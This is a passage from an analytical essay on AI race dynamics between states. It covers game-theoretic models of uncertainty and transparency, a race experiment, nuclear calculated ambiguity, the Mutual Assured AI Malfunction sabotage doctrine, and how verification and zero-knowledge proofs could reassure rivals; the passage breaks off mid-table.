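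A state may be unsure how capable its rival is, or unsure whether more effort will lead anyone to superintelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study the second kind of doubt in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A pause means full safety, while a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system it built. The harm from that catastrophe, *C*, is measured relative to the benefit of winning safely. If *C* is 2, the catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

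Roussel and colleagues find that moderate technological uncertainty makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. By their formulas, two states that are level in a winner-take-all race will each keep to a mutual pause if *C* is at least 1.6 when uncertainty is low (0.1 on their scale). When uncertainty is moderate (0.2), 0.8 is enough. The effect is even bigger for a state whose rival is racing, which will pause alone only if *C* is at least 8.9 under low uncertainty, compared with 2.2 under moderate uncertainty.

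They describe this variable as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the equations it has the same effect as low decisiveness. Their values of 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to decisiveness values of 10 and 5. One state always wins in the model, even if both pause, so superintelligence never turns out to be impossible. Pausing is attractive because luck can outweigh the head start a state gets by racing.

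A state can have this kind of doubt even if it knows exactly what its rival has built. Hiding a model is a poor substitute for such doubt, because the state that hides it still knows its own strength and acts on it. Roussel and colleagues did not model doubt about the rival, but they conjecture that it would also make a pause easier. They base this on work by Armstrong and colleagues, whose results are mixed once teams know their own capability.

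Their model also shows how news of a gap could end a pause. When *C* is 2 and uncertainty is low, two evenly matched states will both pause if each trusts the other to do so. But if one learns that it is 0.2 behind, it will race, because *C* would have to be at least 3.6 for it to pause. The leader prefers to pause even while the laggard races. The laggard then wins about 38 percent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is close to 6 percent, compared with zero if both had paused.

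In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology until it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close will gamble on the technology before it is safe, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' more decisive races, by contrast, the danger is greatest when rivals are level.

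### Progress that rivals see late

In all these models, states either know a rival's capability or don't, but in practice they often find out late. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time and see each other's progress only after a delay. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

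When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race no matter how quickly each can see the other's progress. When the risk is very high, they can hold back even if each sees the other's progress only after a long delay. In between, restraint depends on each firm believing that its rival will start racing if it detects cheating. A firm that speeds up in secret builds a lead until its rival finds out, and the rival cannot take that lead away afterwards, so cheating is worthwhile if the delay is too long.

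In an invented example, two firms each discount future profits by about 20 percent a year, and safety research advances at half their top speed. A firm that races for a year while its rival stands still multiplies its own profits by about 2.7 and cuts its rival's by about 60 percent. If getting ahead of safety research carries about a 10 percent risk of disaster a year, restraint lasts only if each firm can see the other's progress within about eight months. Doubling the risk extends that limit to about 23 months. Delays of several months are realistic, as GPT-4 showed.

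Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay. In their argument for transparency, firms hold back because they know their rivals would catch them cheating. Unlike the argument about worst-case assumptions, this one doesn't depend on what firms think of each other's present strength.

Partial gains in transparency don't always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can't restart, and it worries that its rival may be the type that never stops. If firms trust each other moderately, faster detection can at first make stopping less likely, because each loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither wants to go first. Still faster detection makes stopping possible again. A country that improved its monitoring only partway could therefore be worse off than before, at least for a time.

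### An experiment with visible rivals

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play an online race for money. Each player took the role of a company and, in every round, chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. After the fifth round and each later one, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending. The player who had gone further won 100 units of play money, worth £2.

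The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted a difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, but they found none. A separate test of each player's appetite for risk did not predict Unsafe choices.

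The clearest other pattern was that players became more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In one version of the analysis, this roughly doubled the odds.

The evidence for the claim in the title is much weaker. Among players in pairs where both had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler analysis that averages over all these situations also shows no sign that falling behind makes people reckless.

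Every player could see their opponent's progress, choices and accumulated risk, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding progress would have made them more careful. It does suggest that people copy recklessness they can see. Verified transparency might therefore reinforce rivals' existing caution or recklessness. But the setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and online volunteers playing for a few pounds are a poor guide to how a government that fears for its survival would act. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with leading language models, which, according to the title, behaved more extremely and with less variety than people.

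### What the models leave out

The models by Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Roussel and their colleagues fix in advance what each state knows. Real governments choose what to reveal, and a government with impressive results has different reasons to publish than one with poor results, so a rival might learn something from silence. Everything a state learns in these models is also true, so they don't cover bluffs like Khrushchev's boasts about missiles.

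Spying can also leave one state knowing a lot about a rival that knows little about it, a situation none of these three models allows. Spies can steal methods as well as measure progress, so a secret programme may end up helping a rival catch up if its secrets leak. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that Soviet spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two.

Preventive attack is a more serious omission, because it affects the case in which openness looks best. In the worked example, a known gap of 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 50 to 11 percent because the laggard accepts that it will probably lose. A real laggard could bomb or sabotage the leader's data centres instead. If a wide gap made such an attack likely enough, openness could do more harm by causing a war than good by making an accident less likely.

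The model also fixes the states' capabilities, so they cannot respond to news by spending more. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify this by arguing that such races are usually too short for states to increase their budgets much. Yet the shock of 1957 did lead Washington to expand its weapons programmes. The model's prediction that two states will "compete less" means that they will take more precautions, not that they will build fewer data centres.

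In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine races in which the loser's choices matter too, for example because both states run risky tests. The danger then increases in all three information cases, because each state bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. This version fits AI better, because a country that comes second will still use the AI it has built.

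The historical examples in the paper illustrate the theory but do not test it. The American missile build-up is its example of a race in which a state wrongly thought it was far behind, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented it. But Washington kept building after it learned that it was ahead. The space race fits better, because Washington gave its own satellite programme a higher priority after Sputnik showed how far the Soviets had got. However, Sputnik also publicly embarrassed the American government, which alone might have caused the same reaction.

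### How decisive an AI race would be

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise as the remaining steps become clear. They use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed greatly, and American officials could forecast how long the work would take. They then increased spending sharply, partly because they feared a German bomb.

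To express decisiveness in months for AI, suppose that taking every precaution would delay a country by a year. The model's unit of capability is the amount a country would give up for full safety, so a capability gap of 0.25 is a three-month lead, roughly what some current comparisons of American and Chinese models show. At a decisiveness of 4, luck typically shifts one country's finish relative to the other's by about five months. The shift is a little under three months at 8 and about six weeks at 16.

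Luck makes the race between the two countries indecisive only if it affects them differently. The race would be indecisive if the country behind had a real chance of finding a breakthrough first or copying one quickly. But if superintelligence turns out to be ten years further away than anyone expects, it is further away for both countries, and the leader is still ahead. Disagreement about when superintelligence will arrive is therefore not a sign that the race is indecisive.

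The time that safety takes matters just as much. Suppose relative luck is worth about three months. With an enmity of 0.5, two level countries would then take every precaution if doing so delayed them by less than about six and a half months. If full safety took three years, decisiveness would be above 20 and level rivals would skip most of it. Research that shortens the delay would therefore lead rivals to take more precautions, even if neither country learned anything new about the other.

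The goal of the race also matters. A small lead in a coding model wins customers until a competitor releases something better, so each release may be quite a decisive contest for a modest prize. A race to superintelligence would have a much bigger prize, but nobody has shown where it ends, or that a three-month lead today would last until then. The lead would matter more if AI took over AI research, because the country with the better model could improve it faster and a small advantage might grow.

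Governments act on how decisive they believe the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that excitement about language models could make the race look more decisive than it was, because experts still thought human-level AI was decades away. AI has since advanced much faster than those experts expected, so a government would have more reason today to think the race is near its end.

Disclosure can change these beliefs. A country that proves it has a powerful model shows its rivals where they stand and that such a model can be built. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even demonstrating that something works could increase competition. Inspectors could limit this effect by confirming how large a training run was, or that none took place, without revealing what any resulting model can do.

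## Vague threats, clear threats and the sabotage of AI projects

The race models leave out the possibility that a country losing an AI race might attack the leader's data centres. The laggard can threaten sabotage to slow the leader down, and the leader can threaten to retaliate. Each has to decide how specific to be about what it would do and when.

A government that deliberately keeps this unclear is using calculated ambiguity. The United States has used it for decades regarding chemical and biological attacks. Its experience is relevant to AI but is not evidence for hiding capabilities.

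### Threats that leave something to chance

In 1960 the American economist Thomas Schelling explained how a threat can work even if nobody would want to carry it out. A nuclear power can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over a small territory, because it would be destroyed too. But it can do something that might lead to one unintentionally, such as moving troops into the territory. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

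In an invented example, each side would lose 1,000 points in a nuclear war, and the disputed territory is worth 20 points to the defender and 5 to the attacker. The defender wouldn't choose to lose 1,000 points to keep 20. But with a troop movement that carries a 1 percent risk of war, each side loses 10 points on average, which the defender would accept to keep the territory but the attacker wouldn't accept to take it.

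The American policy on chemical and biological weapons only partly resembles Schelling's threat, because rivals have to guess whether the president would decide to use nuclear weapons, rather than guess the odds of an accident. The United States had given up its own biological weapons and was destroying its chemical ones, so it could not retaliate in kind. It had also promised not to use nuclear weapons against most countries that lacked them. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, quotes Defense Secretary William Perry, who said in 1996 that the response to a chemical attack would be "absolutely overwhelming" but chose not to specify it.

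Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, rejects the common idea that deterrence needs uncertainty. A rival holds back if the damage it would suffer, multiplied by the chance of suffering it, is greater than what it would gain. If an attack is worth 10 points to the rival and retaliation would do 200 points of damage, any chance of retaliation above 5 percent is enough to deter it. A government can therefore be quite vague about using a very destructive weapon and still deter, but a clear threat that rivals believed would deter more.

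The same arithmetic shows why calculated ambiguity about a response works better when the capability behind it is well known. Nobody doubted that the United States had nuclear weapons. Suppose a rival saw a 20 percent chance that the president would use them. If the rival had also thought there was only a 30 percent chance that the weapons existed, its estimate of the chance of nuclear retaliation would have fallen to 6 percent.

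### The warning to Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and by January 1991 an American-led coalition was ready to drive it out. Saddam Hussein had large stocks of chemical weapons, which he had used frequently in the war with Iran (Buch and Sagan, *Why Saddam never used chemical arms*, 2013).

On January 9, Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, and brought a letter for Saddam from President George H.W. Bush. The text, published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, warned Iraq not to use chemical or biological weapons, destroy Kuwait's oil fields or carry out terrorist attacks on coalition members. It added that the American people "would demand the strongest possible response". Bush (1991) told reporters in *The President's News Conference on the Persian Gulf Crisis* that Aziz had refused to carry the letter to Saddam.

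Baker also warned Aziz in person that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the United States would aim to eliminate the Iraqi regime as well as liberate Kuwait. He did not mention nuclear weapons, but later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the United States might use them.

Bush had decided in December not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical or biological ones. He and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote in their memoirs that they left this ambiguous in public because they saw no point in weakening any deterrent effect. The Americans were clear, however, about the punishment they did intend.

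Other officials had trouble sticking to the policy. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition's forces, had secretly proposed an explicit nuclear threat. When the White House decided against one, he told reporters that the rules of the campaign would probably change if Saddam used weapons of mass destruction. A Marine general promised that the response would be "something terrible" and later admitted he had made that up. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney mentioned that Israel might retaliate with unconventional weapons, although neither Israel nor the United States officially acknowledged that Israel had any.

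### Why Iraq held back

Iraq did not use its chemical or biological weapons. Wafiq al-Samarrai, who had headed Iraqi military intelligence, later said Saddam was convinced the Americans would respond with nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials gave UN inspectors a similar explanation in 1995.

Sagan gives several reasons to distrust this testimony. Saddam could win sympathy by presenting himself as a victim of nuclear threats. He would also have found it easier to tell his officers that he had spared Iraq a nuclear holocaust than to admit he feared for his own position. Iraq also ignored the rest of Bush's letter when its troops set fire to Kuwaiti oil fields and Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets.

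The letter threatened the same vague punishment for acts of very different seriousness, so Saddam may have guessed that burning oil would not bring the harshest response. Iraq did avoid the act for which Baker had clearly threatened to remove the regime. This fits the idea that the clear threat mattered more than the vague one, though a single case cannot prove it.

Captured Iraqi records have since weakened the case that either threat worked. Golov concludes from them that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal part in protecting Israel from Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. In the talk summarised by The Washington Institute, the historian David Palkki listed practical obstacles, such as technical problems and American air power, as another common explanation for Iraq's restraint. Calculated ambiguity may therefore not be what restrained Iraq, although this is its best-known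 apparent success.

### How a vague threat can bind its maker

Sagan mainly objects that vague threats can draw a government into a war it did not want. A threat can raise what a leader would lose by backing down, even though it doesn't change the country's strength or interests, which rivals can judge for themselves. If a rival goes ahead anyway, the leader may feel obliged to act to protect his reputation. Sagan calls this the "commitment trap".

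His main example is Cuba. In September 1962, President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union placed offensive missiles there, without saying what he would do. When he learned in October that the missiles were there, he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." He believed that doing nothing after his warnings would increase the danger, and chose a naval blockade.

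Kennedy's warnings also came too late to deter anyone, because the Soviets had already decided to send the missiles. Sagan even blames the trap for causing the crisis. That seems too strong, since a president who had said nothing in September would still have faced Soviet missiles close to Florida and elections in November. But the recordings show that Kennedy felt pressure from his own vague threat.

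A government as large as America's also struggles to stay vague. In 1996, Perry told senators that conventional retaliation was no longer necessary against chemical weapons, which implied that retaliation would be nuclear. A month later, another Pentagon official named the nuclear bomb he would use on a suspected chemical weapons plant in Libya. The backlash led the Pentagon to publicly deny considering nuclear weapons against the plant, which ended the ambiguity. In 1998, the general in charge of American nuclear forces told reporters that, under American policy, nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction.

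The French strategist Bruno Tertrais doubts that the trap exists. He argues that if a president never promised a nuclear response, his reputation doesn't require one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on No First Use* (2009) replies that Tertrais relies on reputation himself when he warns that allies would lose faith in American protection if the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Syria offers evidence for both sides, because President Obama's warning put him under pressure to strike without forcing him to. He called the use of chemical weapons a "red line" in 2012. After the Ghouta attack in August 2013, he came close to ordering air strikes, but then accepted a deal to remove Syria's chemical weapons.

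Vague threats can also make a frightened rival more dangerous. Sagan cites evidence that in 1991 Saddam authorised officers in a special unit to use chemical and biological weapons if Baghdad suffered a nuclear attack. A false report of such an attack, or one reckless officer, could then have started the exchange that the American threat was meant to prevent. In a later essay, Sagan proposes replacing calculated nuclear threats against biological attacks and cyberattacks with defences that would make such attacks fail.

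### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, applied the idea of deterrence to superintelligence. They expect that no great power would let a rival gain complete dominance through AI. If one country tried, others would sabotage its project, and fear of sabotage might stop any country from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

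The sabotage could start with covert interference and move on to open cyberattacks. Missile strikes on data centres would be a last resort. Under the scheme, governments would discuss these steps in advance, so that each side knows what to expect. Data centres would be built far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and rivals would have ways to check what the data centres are doing.

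Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack, MAIM threatens to stop an AI project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. The paper adds that the saboteur doesn't need to be identified, because an AI developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back no matter who is behind it.

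*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that threats of sabotage may be the default between AI rivals. It cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of German nuclear work in the Second World War and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. None of these targets could have struck the United States with nuclear missiles at the time. An attack on Chinese or American laboratories would be much riskier for the attacker.

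MAIM can deter only a government that expects its rivals to notice what it is doing. Suppose a government values winning the race at 10 points, being sabotaged at −10 and holding back at 0. It will race unless the chance of being stopped is above 50 percent. If sabotage stops 80 percent of the attempts that rivals detect, they must detect more than five in eight to deter it. The paper on avoiding extinction therefore treats good visibility on both sides and the ability to carry out sabotage as conditions of stability.

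Iskander Rehman and other RAND researchers doubt that even good visibility would be enough. They argue that a country loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or a rival destroys it. In the example, being sabotaged would then be worth 0 rather than −10, and any chance of success would make racing worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and would show its hostile intentions by refusing to talk. Both would make racing less attractive, but it is hard to say whether they would deter a government that expected to rule the world.

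### Striking a harmless project and missing a dangerous one

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals could not see each other's progress well enough to make MAIM stable. He says American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and sabotage it. They might also fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory was using a powerful new design, and act too late or not at all.

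The harder a government tries to avoid missing a real bid for dominance, the more often it will attack a harmless project, and vice versa. In a hypothetical example, one in ten suspicious projects is a real bid for dominance, and a government attacks whenever its analysts raise the alarm.

| Quality of intelligence | Real bids missed | Attacks that hit harmless projects |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for 80% of real bids and 10% of harmless projects | 20% | 53% |
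| Same sources, but analysts raise the alarm sooner: 95% and 30% | 5% | 74% |
| Better sources: 95% and 2% | 5% | 16% |

A government most afraid of missing a bid would move from the first row to the second, and three quarters of its attacks would hit harmless projects. Only better information reduces both missed bids and attacks on harmless projects. Threats of sabotage therefore depend on something close to verified transparency, and would be most dangerous between countries that leave each other uncertain about their AI capabilities.

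Arnold gives several reasons why such information would be hard to get. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek built its R1 model with far less hardware than its American competitors used, and the model surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025. Research is also spread over many laboratories and sites, and progress could come in bursts too quick for spies to follow. Spies might also steal what they find, so a laboratory could not tell whether a rival was checking on it or copying it.

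MAIM would also give states a reason to look weaker than they are. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to frighten the Americans, but a government that expected sabotage would hide its successes and publish its failures. Its rivals would know this and might distrust reassuring evidence even when it was true.

Arnold also fears that each side might strike first because it expects the other to. This fear is less convincing than his argument about mistakes. A country that lost its largest data centre would still have its missiles and hackers, so striking first would not protect the attacker from retaliation. It would make more sense to fear a first strike in the last weeks before a breakthrough, if one side thought that whoever kept its data centres running would win everything.

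### Red lines for AI

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but they blame the race to superintelligence for this, not MAIM. They argue that governments would spy on each other and consider sabotage anyway, and that agreed steps would be safer than improvised ones. This is a fair reply if sabotage would happen anyway. But if most governments would otherwise hold back from attacking a nuclear power's companies, a doctrine that treats such attacks as normal could make them more likely.

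They propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems do without people. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years according to most projections. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Abecassis writes that the key assumption behind any such plan is that there is some level of progress outsiders can detect and stop in time.

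Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit by taking down the power grid. Laws also restrain people despite using vague words such as "reasonable".

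These examples differ from AI because the events in them are easier to detect. Everyone would notice a city without electricity, a court can find out what a defendant did before it applies a vague law, and Bush's letter forbade things that Americans would have noticed. A government can be vague about its response to an event that both sides can see, but with AI it may be unclear whether the event has happened. American laboratories could hand research over to AI gradually, so that no single day marked the start of recursion. If China were also vague about its limits, Americans would have to guess both what China had seen and what it would tolerate.

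### How likely sabotage is

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three claims, with the United States ahead and China as the likely saboteur:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months.
3. The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war.

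He gives them probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, which makes the whole chain about 25 percent likely.

He doubts the first claim partly because of limits on what China could know. He expects Chinese spies to follow American progress fairly well, because American laboratories are poorly protected. But many influential people in China are sceptical that today's kind of AI can lead to superintelligence, and even with good intelligence on a model, they would not know how it would affect the balance of power. China might also not notice a very fast breakthrough in time, while slow progress might never give the United States a lead large enough to fear.

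On the second claim, Delaney thinks China would be reluctant to trust American promises once the United States could break them without consequences. However, missile strikes on American soil could start a nuclear war, and China might prefer to keep up by copying American models. Less drastic options include hiring criminals to cut a data centre's cables. The third claim depends on American politics. Voters would probably not want to risk a nuclear war for supremacy in AI, but officials might see concessions as weakness or think China was bluffing.

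The figures are one analyst's judgement, and small changes to them affect the total. If China were only half as likely to carry out the sabotage, the total would fall below 13 percent. Delaney's estimate is also for a delay of at least six months, not a lasting peace. He argues that a longer arrangement would depend on verification, because a country that can't confirm that its rival is holding back will be tempted to break out first.

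His advice shows how much views on sabotage affect decisions about openness. Someone who wanted MAIM to work would keep American laboratories below the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China could see inside and would have less reason to use missiles. If the goal were instead for the United States to win, the better policy would be to protect the laboratories and threaten severe retaliation. Keeping security lower would also make it easier for spies and criminals to steal the models.

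*Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to racing because deterrence would slow both sides down, but it warns that if laboratories became immune to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. A government that feared its rival's progress would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

### A long uncertain period or a fast race

If doubt about a rival's progress is so dangerous, getting through the uncertain period quickly might be safer. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree among themselves about this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do a broad range of important tasks as well as people or better.

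Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, when states know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are or what they would fight over. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow led to repeated crises. She would shorten the period before AGI by developing it quickly and with moderate openness, so that rivals could see test results and roughly how much compute each project used. AGI might then help governments predict how others would react in a crisis.

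Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, considers the speed itself dangerous. He points out that AI companies used to hold back some models for many months before release, but now often describe outside testing that lasted only days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage expects governments to cut corners in the same way. He notes that the nuclear powers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and set up ways to communicate, whereas AI could change the military balance within weeks or months. A state that expected its nuclear deterrent to become useless that quickly might feel it had to strike first.

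Kreps and Brundage both want rivals to see more of each other's work. The benefits Kreps expects come mostly from this openness rather than from speed. Fast competition gives companies reasons to hide their best models. It also leaves less time to check a worrying report, which was one of Arnold's concerns. Kreps's Cold War example is mixed, because better information did not end the dangerous period by itself. The Cuban Missile Crisis came a year after American satellites had settled the question of the missile gap.

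She also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since 2025 has been much closer to his forecast. If he is right, the long uncertain period that worries her may turn out to be short, whatever governments do.

### Beliefs and facts

In the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. Another contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, doubts that AGI could make a nuclear power helpless. That country could use decoys, move its missiles and keep command systems off the internet, and an attacker could never test a plan to destroy everything at once. Even if Fearon is right, a government that believed otherwise might attack to stop a weapon that would not have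 worked.

This limits what inspectors could achieve. Even if they reported a model's test scores accurately, Chinese generals could still disagree about whether such a model would help the Americans find Chinese submarines. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell the military value of AGI, but admits that companies have strong reasons to oversell it because they need investors. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the idea behind MAIM as an example of hype about AI and deterrence. Even if the idea is hype, it could encourage an attack by persuading officials that a rival's superintelligence would be the end of their country.

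Mueller also compares clear threats with vague ones. An explicit red line is more believable, but it lets a rival safely do anything short of crossing it, while a vague threat may keep the rival further away. Governments also dislike explicit commitments because they want to keep their options open. Neither kind of threat works well against an attacker who expects to stay anonymous, which is more likely with a cyberattack than with missiles. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI programme may not help either, because a country that is losing the race might gladly give up its weaker programme to destroy its rival's stronger one.

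The leading country can also protect its data centres or reassure its rivals, but protection can undermine reassurance because a well-protected site looks more like part of a bid for dominance. Mueller recommends measures that protect without threatening anyone, such as spare capacity and better ways of tracing attacks. He also notes that China may not want to attack. It might let the United States bear the cost of inventing AGI, then copy the result and try to make better use of it.

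### How much reassurance rivals need

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines ways for the United States to convince rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to destroy their governments or end their independence. If a rival were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power and wanted to use it this way, hardly any promise would be enough to prevent an attack. But the rival may doubt that AI can give anyone such power, that the United States is on course to get it, or that Americans would use it to trample others. Modest reassurance could then be enough.

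As an example with invented numbers, suppose China would attack only if it saw more than a 20 percent chance of being trampled. The table shows how aggressive China could believe the United States is and still not attack.

| Chance that AI can give overwhelming power | Chance that the US is on course to get it | Highest tolerable chance that the US would use it to trample China |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20% |
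| 70% | 70% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |

In the last row, China could believe there was as much as an 80 percent chance that the United States would use such power against it and still have no reason to attack. If American laboratories then proved that they had a model that could overwhelm China, the first row would apply, and China might attack even though American intentions had not changed. This is a better argument for ambiguity than most because it explains how doubt about a capability could prevent a war.

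But this works only if doubt makes China less afraid. If Chinese officials assumed the worst about a model they could not see, their estimates would start near the first row, and disclosing a model weaker than they had assumed would calm them. Also, much of the doubt Patell and Guest describe is about the technology itself and would remain even if both countries opened their laboratories.

They discuss several ways the United States could offer reassurance. It could make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow, or look for steps that would make violating that sovereignty very difficult or impossible. Promises are weak because a country with overwhelming power might no longer care about embarrassment, and because a future president might want different things from the current one. However, they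 may not have to last forever. If China expected to catch up within a few years, it would need to trust the United States only until then.

The United States would probably have to reassure its rivals before there is any proof that it has a large lead. An imperfect promise may be enough to keep the peace while rivals still doubt that the United States can overpower them, but once they are sure that it can, they will want guarantees that nobody yet knows how to provide.

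## Why a state able to prove its capabilities might stay silent

A government could try to reassure its rivals by proving that it has not built the AI they fear. Even if the proof left no room for doubt and exposed no trade secrets, the government might decline to provide it, because simply knowing that it lacks this AI could be very useful to its rivals.

### What a true statement gives away

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that convinces someone a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A country could use one to prove that none of its training runs has used more than 100 units of compute. Its algorithms, data and customers would stay secret, but the proof would still imply a rough upper limit on how strong its AI can be.

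If a country proves that its largest training run used at most 100 units of compute, a rival whose largest run used 300 learns that it has used at least three times as much. If the rival had feared that the country was at 500, it no longer needs to hurry, and it could give up some of its lead to work on safety. It could also decide that this is a good moment to demand concessions, or to tighten export controls so that the country stays behind.

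A rival whose largest run used 30 units learns from the proof that the country has used at most about three times as much. This reassures the rival if it had feared 500. If it had assumed about 50, the proof won't reassure it and may alarm it, because it will wonder why the country didn't prove a lower number.

A country that wants to look harmless will prove the lowest ceiling it truthfully can, so if it proves that its largest training run stayed below 100, rivals can guess that the run was close to 100. It could hide more by proving only that the run stayed below 1,000, but that would reassure hardly anyone. If a treaty sets the ceiling, rivals can't infer anything from the number, but they could still infer something if the country stopped providing proof. A country that renews its proof every three months and then stops has effectively revealed a larger run.

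Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability, since better algorithms or a stolen model can make up for a smaller training run. A stronger rival that treated the compute ceiling as a limit on capability might therefore overestimate its lead, and a nervous rival might not find the proof very reassuring.

### What inspectors learn along the way

In practice, inspections reveal more than whether the statement being checked is true. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Arming is expensive, so two states could usually both gain by negotiating the outcome that arming would produce and saving the money. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why they don't, because a state can let inspectors in. But inspections thorough enough to confirm that a state is complying may also reveal information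 that would help a rival defeat it.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, country A worries that country B will arm. A deal works only if B is open enough that A would probably catch it cheating, but closed enough that A wouldn't do better by attacking or out-arming B with the help of what it has learned. If A's own spies and satellites are good enough to deter cheating, the two countries can make a deal without inspectors. If not, they need a level of access that meets both requirements, and there may not be one.

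The requirements clash in this example, which puts invented numbers into the model's formulas. A and B share something worth 1 point a year, or 10 points in total if they value each year 10 percent less than the one before. Without a deal, they end up in a conflict that leaves each with 4 points. Under the best deal A would accept, B gets 6. B can cheat by spending 0.1 points a year on a secret arms programme, which has a 30 percent chance of succeeding each year and would bring B's total to 9. If A catches B, the deal ends in the same conflict. B complies only if A has at least a 56 percent chance of detecting the cheating in any year when the programme hasn't yet succeeded.

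Suppose A's spies alone would have a 30 percent chance. Inspectors can raise that chance, but they also improve A's prospects in a conflict at B's expense. The deal has to give A at least what it could get by exploiting what the inspectors learn, and B at least what it could get by expelling them and arming openly. The 10 points are not enough for both once inspections raise A's result in a conflict from 4 to more than about 4.6.

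| Advantage A gains per extra 10 percentage points of detection | Detection needed to deter B | Highest detection that is safe for B | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 100% | Yes |
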